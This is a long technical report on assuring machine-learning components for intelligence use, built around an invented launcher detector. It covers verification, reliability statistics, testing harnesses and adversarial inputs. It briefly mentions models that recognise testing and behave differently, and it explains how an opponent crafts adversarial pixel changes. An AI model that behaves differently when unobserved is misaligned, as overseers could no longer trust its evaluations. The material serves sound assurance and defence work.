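The extra trust in the face-matching program looks unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's test, because the algorithm had not improved. However, the high-scoring version was a better system in one respect, because it gave officers information that might have helped them decide when to overrule the algorithm. Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether officers' trust followed the algorithm's accuracy from pair to pair, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was warranted. It does undermine the idea that a good scorecard is enough for an agency to expect good decisions. The scorecard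 records whether a tool supplies the sort of information a careful analyst would want, but an agency still has to find out whether the tool is right and whether the information helps.

### A trust model for the launcher detector

The figures in the trust model below are invented. Every row concerns the same users and the same component. The users are the analyst who opens the flagged tiles and the commander who reads her report. The component is version 4 of the detector, meaning one file of weights, one threshold and one release of the tile-cutting program. The steerability row is short because a narrow detector has only one objective, and it would be much longer for a language model. The evidence column has no fixed format because each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

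| Property | Behaviour claimed | Conditions | Adversary | Cost if wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A flag means that the tile contains a mobile missile launcher, and not merely concrete or a long truck | Clear daylight images of desert from one type of satellite | None | The detector does the wrong job, perhaps with good test scores | Open |
| Reliability | It flags at least 95% of launchers and at most 1% of empty tiles, month after month | As above, with a launcher in about one tile in 1,000 | None | Launchers go unexamined, and the commander treats an area as clear | Open |
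| Robustness | It flags at least 80% of launchers | Haze, snow, unfamiliar ground, nets and paint | An enemy who can disguise launchers but cannot reach the software | The detector misses the launchers that the enemy most wants to hide | Open |
| Integrity | The weights, threshold and training data are the ones that the agency examined | From the collection of the training images to each day's use | An intruder or a supplier's employee who can alter files | The evidence in every other row may describe a different detector | Open |
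| Steerability | Engineers can retrain it to find a new type of launcher without losing the old ones | Several hundred labelled images of the new type | None | The detector keeps looking for last year's launchers | Open |
| Controllability | The agency notices a fall in performance within a week and can return to searching by hand | Enough trained analysts on duty to take over | An enemy who times his movements for the changeover | Misses accumulate while everyone believes that the detector works | Open |

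## Correctness: what can be specified and what can be proved

The first claim in the launcher detector's trust model is that a flagged tile contains a mobile missile launcher, and its evidence column is still open. A component can be correct only relative to a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check the component against. Engineers can write one for a stall warning, but if nobody can write one for the launcher detector, it is hard to see what would count as evidence that the detector is correct.

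### The argument from specification

The worry can be put as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. To verify a component, engineers need a specification of what it should do.
2. They use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a launcher in an image.
3. So nobody can verify the learned component.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Goodloe calls a requirement an *actionable specification* once engineers have refined it into a precise relation between inputs and outputs. If they know the relation, they know what would count as misbehaviour and can test for it. Engineers building a classifier of bird pictures may have gigabytes of examples, but nobody has a relation that defines a hummingbird, so they lack a *test oracle*, a way to tell whether the answer to a new input is right.

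Testers also can't easily measure how thoroughly they have tested a neural network. For the most critical aircraft software, their tests have to cover every possible outcome of every decision in the code. A common equivalent for a neural network is to activate every neuron, which Goodloe considers easy and not very meaningful.

Both premises need qualifying. Engineers sometimes train a component to do a job that ordinary software already does, because the trained version needs less computing power. Goodloe's example is aircraft fuel management, where the old program's specification would still apply. The first premise is also unclear about how complete the specification must be. If it must be complete, the conclusion is only that nobody can verify everything the detector should do, and engineers may still be able to prove some things about it.

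### The conflict with ISO 26262

Carmakers ran into this problem with ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars. They set a safety goal for each hazard, such as following another car too closely. They then refine the goals in steps until every unit of software has its own requirements, and check each step against the one before. This process fails for a component that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like.

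The standard lists 83 methods for software, from coding guidelines to tests. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of it engineers could still use for machine learning. They calculated one share for verification methods (such as inspecting the code) and another for testing methods, giving a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one.

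| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians has neither advantage, so engineers can keep at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods. These figures describe the conflict as of 2018. Standards bodies have since issued guidance on AI, including a 2024 technical report that the National Academies cite.

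Salay and Czarnecki proposed rewriting the requirement so that engineers would first have to show that they need a learned component. If they could specify the task completely and a programmed component would be acceptable, they would have to use one. Where a complete specification is impossible, they would write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data.

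Goodloe gives nearly the opposite advice. He wants people to build learned systems where they have actionable specifications, and he treats perception as a research problem. The first rule reserves machine learning for the tasks that are hardest to verify, while his excludes most of the tasks people want it for. An agency looking for launchers has no conventional program to use instead, so it has to either keep searching by hand or find out how much it can establish from data and partial specifications.

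### Data as the specification

Labelled data can stand in for a written specification, but they cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. If a tile has 64 by 64 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10^9,864 possible tiles, and an agency that labels a million has specified the right answer only for those. Most of the others are meaningless noise, but the ones that look like real ground are still far too many to label. Salay and Czarnecki object that a specification is valuable because it covers cases that nobody has listed. They add that training can't also serve as verification, because it fits the weights to the same labelled examples.

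An intelligence agency's labelled data can also specify only what the labellers could see. If the labellers overlooked launchers under camouflage nets, the data specify that those tiles are empty, and a detector that matches the data perfectly will be wrong about them.

Engineers can, however, write requirements for the data. The National Academies suggest dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and stating how much training data each one needs. An agency might ask for 500 examples of launchers in every combination of season, ground and sun angle, and then count them. The count would reveal whether every launcher in the collection stood on concrete. But this checks only the data, and concluding that good data will produce a good detector still depends on the assumption of smoothness. Goodloe hopes mathematicians will learn to compute geometric features of a data set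 that any correct component must conform to, which would give engineers a specification they could act on. He describes this as basic research.

### Properties that hold for every input

A *partial specification* is a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy, including pairs whose inputs nobody has collected. Salay and Czarnecki give examples for pedestrians. An object eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs almost certainly is one, though this description doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair.

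They also describe *invariants*, which are changes to the input that should not affect the answer, such as moving the whole picture one pixel to the right. In symbols, F(g(x)) = F(x) for every picture x, where F is the classifier and g is the change.

The upright figure illustrates what Salay and Czarnecki call the *grounding problem*. To check the rule, an engineer would have to define "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which is no easier than defining "pedestrian". Defining a launcher as a truck that carries a missile tube has the same problem. A limit on size is easier to check if the detector also outlines what it finds, because engineers know the scale of a satellite picture and software can measure the outline. But the limit is a weak property, because a detector that never flags anything satisfies it.

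Invariants are more useful for the first row of the trust model. Engineers don't need to define a launcher to know that it is still there after they edit an image to replace the concrete beneath it with sand. The National Academies recommend tests of this kind, which change the backgrounds of images and check whether the answers change. A detector that had learned to find concrete instead of launchers would fail them quickly. The tests cover only the altered images, but they are probably the most useful evidence an agency can get for that row.

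### Requirements on the system

Sometimes engineers can place the requirement elsewhere in the system. A car that avoids every obstacle within 10 metres does not need a component that tells pedestrians from other obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki think engineers could specify and program obstacle detection using radar and laser sensors. This approach fails if a collision with one of two obstacles is unavoidable, because it then matters which one is a person. Goodloe similarly notes that software can check whether a learned autopilot has kept an aircraft inside a permitted area, but not whether a classifier has recognised a Persian cat.

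The same approach suits a cyber-defence agent. The rule "never disconnect more than five machines an hour" is precise, and simpler software around the agent can enforce it, whereas "disconnect only machines that an intruder controls" is about as hard to specify as a launcher. The approach helps the launcher detector much less, because the agency wants the detector's answers themselves.

### How a proof works

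Engineers can try to prove that a neural network's output has a precise property for every input in a chosen region, even when the region contains infinitely many inputs. A program called a *verifier* calculates limits on the output layer by layer, a method called *bound propagation*. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It finishes with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

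A miniature detector with two inputs is enough to show this. The inputs x1 and x2 are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and the detector raises a flag if its output y is above zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- y = h1 − h2

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The region covers x1 from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.2. The property is y > 0, so a proof would show that the detector flags every picture in the region.

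The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest at 0.4 − 0.2 and largest at 0.6 − 0.1, so h1 lies in [0.2, 0.5]. By the same reasoning, h2 lies in [0, 0.3]. So y is at least 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This range includes negative numbers, so the verifier has not proved the property.

The property is still true. A value of −0.1 would require x1 to be 0.4 in the first formula and 0.6 in the second at the same time. Neither expression inside a ReLU is negative in this region, so the ReLUs have no effect and y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2·x2. The x1 terms cancel, and the exact range of y is [0.1, 0.3]. The best verifiers exploit such cancellations by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals.

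Splitting the region into four equal strips along x1 also proves the property. In the first strip, where x1 runs from 0.4 to 0.45, h1 is at least 0.2 and h2 is at most 0.15, so y is at least 0.05. The other three strips give the same lower limit. Two strips would not have been enough, because they give a lower limit of zero.

A verifier can also split on the ReLUs. If x1 can go as low as 0.3, the expression inside h2 is sometimes negative, so the formula y = 0.5 − 2·x2 no longer holds everywhere. Where x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, the formula holds and y is at least 0.1. Where the sum is smaller, h2 is zero and y = x1 − x2, which is also at least 0.1. Every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could require 2^300 cases in the worst case. In practice, good bounds settle most of the cases early.

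### Collision avoidance as a test case

Much of the early work on such proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The version researchers study has 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state, such as distance and speed, and scores five possible turn advisories. Goodloe cites collision avoidance as a task with actionable specifications, since engineers already know how to build it by conventional means. Each input is a physical quantity, so setting a range for each one defines a situation that a pilot could describe.

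Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. In the original experiments, a proof could take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers now solve all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and refuting 47. Each refutation gives engineers an exact situation in which the network breaks the property.

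### The competition results of 2026

Thirteen verifiers entered the competition, whose main track had 3,373 cases. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. That share overstates the field's progress, because nearly a third of the cases involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. Alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six of the 24 problem sets show how much the difficulty varies.

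| Networks | Weights | Input region | Solved | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around reworded versions of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 | 93 | 6 |
| A large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
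| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every brightness value | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of up to 1 to 15 levels in every brightness value | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that these methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The result for VGGNet-16 is a partial exception, though some of its cases change only a single pixel. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, pose a second difficulty because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers in the competition are far smaller than VGGNet-16, and none of the competition's networks is a general-purpose language model.

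The traffic-sign networks classify between 82% and 96% of German test pictures correctly, yet no verifier proved a single one of their 45 properties. Engineers can make proofs easier by training a network for them, but they pay for it in accuracy. In one set of networks trained this way, the best-proved one classified 84% of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, a verifier could prove that no change of up to 2/255 in the brightness values would spoil a correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design managed only 57% and 35%. (Averaging a network's answers over noisy copies of an input gives a different, statistical kind of guarantee.)

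Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported results from one entrant, whose author blames a late bug in the code that reports counterexamples. They counted 94 from the verifier that came fourth and one from the winner. Act reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while no other verifier reported more than 123. Act may be better at these cases, but a false proof would be hard to catch because the people who built the set had removed most of the cases with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases without a recorded error, although its creators had an AI coding tool write it in two months.

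An agency that relies on a verifier's verdict makes the verifier a trusted component. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to supply proofs with their verdicts so that other people can check the results. A smaller problem is that many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so an output very close to the limit may be within it on one machine and outside it on another.

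### Small regions and the meaning of a picture

The property in many of the image cases is *local robustness*. Goodloe gives the usual definition, under which a network N is locally robust at a picture x0 if N(x) = N(x0) for every x within a small distance δ of x0. The definition does not require N(x0) to be correct. If the detector wrongly flags a picture of a fuel truck as a launcher, a proof of local robustness at that picture establishes that it will also flag every picture within δ of it.

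Suppose the detector is right about x0, and the region allows each of the 4,096 pixels in a tile to be up to one level brighter or darker. The region then contains about 10^1,954 different tiles, far too many to test, all of which look the same to a person. Moving the launcher one pixel to the side may change some pixels by 100 levels where its dark edge meets pale concrete. The new tile is then far outside the region, although no analyst would notice the difference. Images of a launcher in snow or under a net are also outside the region.

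The sentence classifiers have a similar limitation. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that processes the list. A harmless rewording can produce a list outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

For ACAS Xu, engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a box of inputs because the inputs are distance and speed. Nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, a region that contains every picture of a launcher and nothing else. Such a definition would be the missing specification. Without it, each proof about an image covers only that image and slight variations of it. Even if an agency could prove local robustness for 66% of its test tiles, it would need statistics to estimate the share for new satellite tiles.

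## Reliability: what testing can and cannot show

Proofs cover little of what the launcher detector will process, so most of the evidence about it has to come from running it on labelled tiles and counting its mistakes. The reliability claim in its trust model is that it flags at least 95% of launchers and at most 1% of empty tiles, month after month. Statistical methods can turn a count of mistakes into an upper bound on how often a component fails, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold for learned components.

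### The bound from tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, the chance of 100 passes in a row is about 90%, so 100 passes are weak evidence that p is any lower than that. The chance of 2,995 passes in a row is just under 5%. An engineer who has seen 2,995 passes and no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below one in 1,000.

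For other values of p, the engineer needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many passes.

"95% confidence" means that a component with a failure probability of one in 1,000 or worse had at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the component is good enough.

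The same bound applies to a component that runs continuously, with hours in place of tests.

| Claimed failure rate | Hours needed without a failure | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A learned component is unlikely to pass every test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that the software in self-driving cars will have faults. Engineers can allow for some failures if they run more tests. To support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the launcher detector finds at least 95% of launchers, they could show it 59 launchers and require it to find them all. But a detector that actually finds 97% would have only a 17% chance of passing. If they use 1,000 launchers,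 they can allow up to 38 misses at the same confidence, and the 97% detector would pass more than nine times in ten. Testing can therefore readily support the claim about the detector, provided that the agency has pictures of 1,000 launchers.

### One failure in a billion hours

The last row of the table is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

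Testing for very rare failures takes too long, even with many copies of a system running at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

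Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the tests of a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times.

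Another approach is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, as long as the versions fail independently. If they don't, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so it is more likely to make the others fail too. The same problem could arise if an agency adds a radar satellite to the launcher detector. If each sensor misses 5% of launchers independently, both miss only 0.25%, but if the same launchers are hard for both, the figure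 could be close to 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely software is to keep running without failure, as judged by someone who began with no opinion about it. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. A good record with earlier projects adds little. If a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, similar reasoning gives its next project an 11 in 12 chance of success, far below the certainty an airliner needs.

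These results concern components whose failure would cause a catastrophe that nothing else in the system could prevent. They don't rule out measuring the reliability of a detector that may miss one launcher in 20. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The testing time needed depends heavily on how often a component has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would need about 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million if a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that few real-time systems are like this, and that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

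### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on which prior the assessor chooses.

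In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that a system meets its design goal, and calculates the result with the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the 3/p bound, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe requires 275 million miles without a death.

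Suppose the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior then gives a 90% chance that it is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than a human. The odds are then 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The safer car would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death and the worse one a 47% chance, so a clean record over that distance multiplies the odds by about 2.1, to 19 to 1. The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of the 275 million given by the 3/p bound, which ignores the prior. An assessor who begins only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than that bound requires.

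Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't create evidence, so the 90% prior confidence needs support from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by ordinary methods. An agency could make a similar case for the software that limits a cyber-defence agent to disconnecting five machines an hour. It would have a much weaker case that the launcher detector recognises launchers. Littlewood and Strigini had already found that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours can expect a million hours without failure only if they practically believed that before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference makes this prior belief explicit, so that other people can challenge it.

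### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/p bound depends on four assumptions:

1. The tests are independent of one another.
2. Somebody knows the right answer to each test.
3. The component stays the same after the tests.
4. The tests represent the conditions of use.

Independence is doubtful when many tests come from few sources. Tiles from one satellite photograph, for example, share the same haze and sun angle. Suppose the engineers test the detector on 3,000 tiles from 30 photographs. In the worst case, all the tiles in a photograph pass or fail together, so the engineers have in effect run only 30 tests. Thirty passes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, whereas 3,000 independent passes would show that it is below 0.1%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures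 from independence can change the conclusion significantly.

It is hard to tell whether an output was correct when acting on it changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show that it had to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation. A cyber-defence agent that disconnects a server creates the same problem, because no data leaves the server afterwards whether or not there was an intruder.

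Records can also be too coarse. If a log shows only that the monitor failed four times, assessors cannot tell whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. Salako and Muhammad show that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

The assumption that the component stays the same fails whenever engineers retrain it. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing an updated car would need after the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, it needs no new testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original car's 69 million because the strong belief in the design goal applied only to the old version. Retraining a detector to recognise a new launcher changes weights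 that it also uses to recognise the old ones, so certainty that nothing got worse is hard to justify without testing it again.

### How the conditions of use drift away from the tests

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that the tests represent the conditions of use. The National Academies describe three causes, including gaps in the training data and training on simulated images. A detector trained on clear desert images may do badly in a dust storm, even though the agency always meant to use it in such conditions. Engineers use simulated images when real examples are scarce, as with photographs of an enemy's newest launcher, and the detector may then learn details of the simulated images that real launchers lack.

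Shift can also happen without any new kind of input, when cases that were rare in training become common. Training reduces the average error, so it favours common cases over rare ones. If 2% of the training launchers stood in forest, a detector could miss most of those and still find 95% overall. It would then miss most launchers if the enemy moved them into the forest. The National Academies mention the same problem in medicine, where a system trained on patients at a university hospital makes more mistakes at a hospital that treats a different mix of people.

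One remedy is to set an accuracy target for each scenario instead of for the average. This makes the test much larger. If the engineers check the 95% claim separately for 12 combinations of season and ground, using 1,000 pictures of launchers for each, they need 12,000 pictures.

The National Academies also want each learned component to have a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. Novelty detectors make mistakes too, because a network learns only the features that its training task required. If every launcher in the training data had the same number of axles, the network may never have learned to count axles, and the detector could miss a new launcher that has more of them. Engineers can test the detector on kinds of vehicle that they kept out of training, but they can't check before deployment whether those vehicles resemble the enemy's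 future ones.

### Right 99% of the time in the test and 8.7% in the field

A detector's flags can become much less trustworthy even if it recognises launchers just as well as before. In the earlier invented example, the detector finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of tiles without one. Engineers often put many launchers in a test set, because a random sample of tiles would contain hardly any. Suppose they use 5,000 tiles with launchers and 5,000 without, and compare the result with 100,000 tiles from the field, where one in 1,000 has a launcher.

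| | Test set | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a launcher | 5,000 | 100 |
| Tiles without one | 5,000 | 99,900 |
| Correct flags | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms | 50 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 8.7% |
| Share of all tiles judged correctly | 97% | 99% |

In the test, 4,750 of the detector's 4,800 flags are correct, compared with only 95 of 1,094 in the field. The detector's error rates are the same in both, but the field has 999 empty tiles for every launcher, so the 1% of empty tiles it wrongly flags far outnumber the launchers it finds.

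In general, if a share r of tiles contain a launcher, and the detector flags a share h of those tiles and a share f of the rest, then its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is rh/(rh + (1 − r)f). In a valley where one tile in 100 has a launcher, the same detector's precision is 49%.

The last row of the table, the share of all tiles judged correctly, is misleading because it rises in the field even as most of the flags become wrong. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, better than the real one. An agency should therefore ask for the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, and calculate the precision from how common launchers are where it will use the detector. A test set that is half launchers is a sensible way to measure those two rates, as long as nobody assumes the 99% will hold in the field.

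A precision of 8.7% may still be good enough if an analyst reviews the flagged tiles. The analyst opens 1,094 tiles instead of 100,000, which contain 95 of the 100 launchers. The same precision would be disastrous if software passed every flag straight to a strike planner.

### General-purpose models

For a language model, even the phrase "the failure rate" is unclear, because its users give it many different jobs. Suppose it makes a mistake in 2% of summaries and 30% of answers from memory. An office that mostly wants summaries, with one question in ten from memory, gets a mistake 4.8% of the time. An office that divides its requests equally gets one 16% of the time, from the same model. (These figures are invented too.)

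Published error rates differ greatly by task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark of how often language models *hallucinate*, or present invented information as fact. Leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and made up answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. These figures are poor evidence of how often a current model would make a mistake when summarising a document that an analyst gives it, because they predate the models now in use and questions about nonexistent things encourage models to invent answers. But they show why a single reliability score for a language model would be misleading.

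The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models makes this worse. If testers ran one copy of a new model continuously for 30 days without a failure, they could use the 3/p bound to claim a failure rate of at most one in 240 hours. If they ran 1,000 copies without a failure, they could claim at most one in 240,000 hours, but only if the copies worked on independent tasks, and somebody would have to check 720,000 hours of output. Results from the previous version help only to the extent that testers can justify believing the new one is no worse at the same tasks.

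Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation could defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and then stop using it. That is plausible, though operators may equally trust such a model too much.

### Sandia's procedure for learned components

An agency can't use statistics to determine whether it has the right test data. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories developed a procedure for investigating this, modelled on *red teaming*, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. As Smith, Martinez and colleagues describe in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, the assessors agree on the scope, assemble a team that includes machine learning experts, and gather documents. They then find every point where someone could affect the component, plan and run their tests, work out what each failure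 would do to the mission, and write a report. They examine the supporting software, the component's resistance to hostile inputs, and its performance.

To judge performance, the assessors compare the training data with samples from where the agency will use the component. If possible, they retrain the model themselves to see whether they get the same results. They check how the developers separated training data from test data, since a detector trained on half the tiles from a photograph will score unusually well on the other half. They also check that the component performs the same way inside the full system as it does alone, and that someone will monitor the incoming data for changes after deployment.

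The team then rates the risk as high, medium or low in four areas: the data, the model's evaluation, its performance once deployed, and the reasons to trust its individual outputs. A launcher detector with well-documented images but no plan for noticing new camouflage could be low risk for its data and high risk for deployment.

Smith and colleagues also list the training data, the evaluation data and the source code as "critical" for judging performance, meaning that assessors can't judge it satisfactorily without them. An agency that rents a commercial language model usually doesn't get the training data. By this standard, its assessment of the model's performance will be incomplete however many questions it asks the model.

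The procedure is stronger on what to look for than on how much evidence is enough. Its rating scheme contains no error rates or sample sizes, so two teams could reasonably rate the same detector differently. Oddly, the list gives the operational environment a low priority for assessing the model's performance, although it is critical for the assessment as a whole. For the launcher detector, the rarity of launchers in the field accounts for the difference between 99% and 8.7%.

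### The harness the Pentagon asked for

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought a system for testing AI models repeatedly. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reports that they wanted a *harness*, a standard framework into which testers can plug any contractor's model. As new models come out, it would run them against benchmarks for particular missions.

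The request addresses several weaknesses of ordinary testing. A harness would make it easier to collect fresh evidence about each version. It would have to simulate overloaded users and failing networks, to bring the tests closer to real use, and it would have to run automated attacks on the models. It would also compare people working alone, the AI working alone and the two working together. For the launcher detector, that would mean measuring how many launchers the analyst finds with its help, which matters more to the mission than the detector's own score.

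Somebody would still have to do the hardest work, which is to decide which tasks matter for a mission, collect realistic examples and establish the right answers. The request includes a call for help in defining what counts as a good score. A benchmark for finding launchers would have the same gaps as the pictures used to build it, and running it on more models would not fill them.

Reusing a benchmark also weakens it. If developers see the questions or adjust their models until the scores improve, a high score may show only that a model suits those questions. Testers can keep their data secret, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) seems to be doing. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's new evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Secret questions don't help, however, if a model can recognise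 that it is being tested and behaves differently when it is not.

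## Robustness: inputs chosen by an adversary

Statistical bounds on a component's failure rate assume that its inputs arrive more or less by chance, but an enemy who is hiding a missile launcher chooses some of them himself. If the launcher detector fails on one input in a billion, testers who draw inputs at random will probably never see it fail and can justify an excellent reliability claim. That claim does not hold against an opponent who can find one of the failures and present it whenever he likes. Roughly 10^1,954 tiles lie within one brightness level of a given tile, so if one in a billion of them fools the detector, there are about 10^1,945 failures he could use.

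### How an opponent finds a rare failure

A toy detector shows why searching works so much better than chance. It multiplies each of a tile's 4,096 brightness values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and flags the tile if the total is above zero. One tile with a launcher scores 10.

Suppose sensor noise moves every pixel one level up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by about 0.64, and the chance that noise removes the flag is less than one in 10^50. An opponent who knows the weights can darken pixels with positive weights and brighten pixels with negative ones, so that every change lowers the total by 0.01. He can then remove the flag by changing only 1,000 pixels by one level each, which no analyst would notice.

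Real detectors are more complicated, but the calculation that trains a network can also show how to adjust each pixel slightly to change the score. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has made or altered to cause an error. It can be a physical object as well as a digital file. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, cites a visually altered stop sign that a person would easily recognise but a self-driving car's software misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

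### Threat models and the worst case

A *threat model* states what the opponent knows, what he can change and what he wants. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of knowledge. An opponent may have the model's weights, or be able to submit inputs and see the model's scores, or be able to submit inputs and see only its final answers. He might change a few brightness levels in an image file, or the paint on a truck. He might want the model to miss a launcher, or to raise many false alarms.

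N is the network, x is a picture, y is the right answer, and S is the set of changes δ that the opponent may make. The loss L is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

- Ordinary error = average over (x, y) of L(N(x), y)
- Worst-case error = average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(N(x + δ), y) ]

*Robust accuracy* is one minus the worst-case error. The formula leaves out the opponent's knowledge because it assumes that he always finds the most damaging change in S, and an opponent who knows less can do no better than that.

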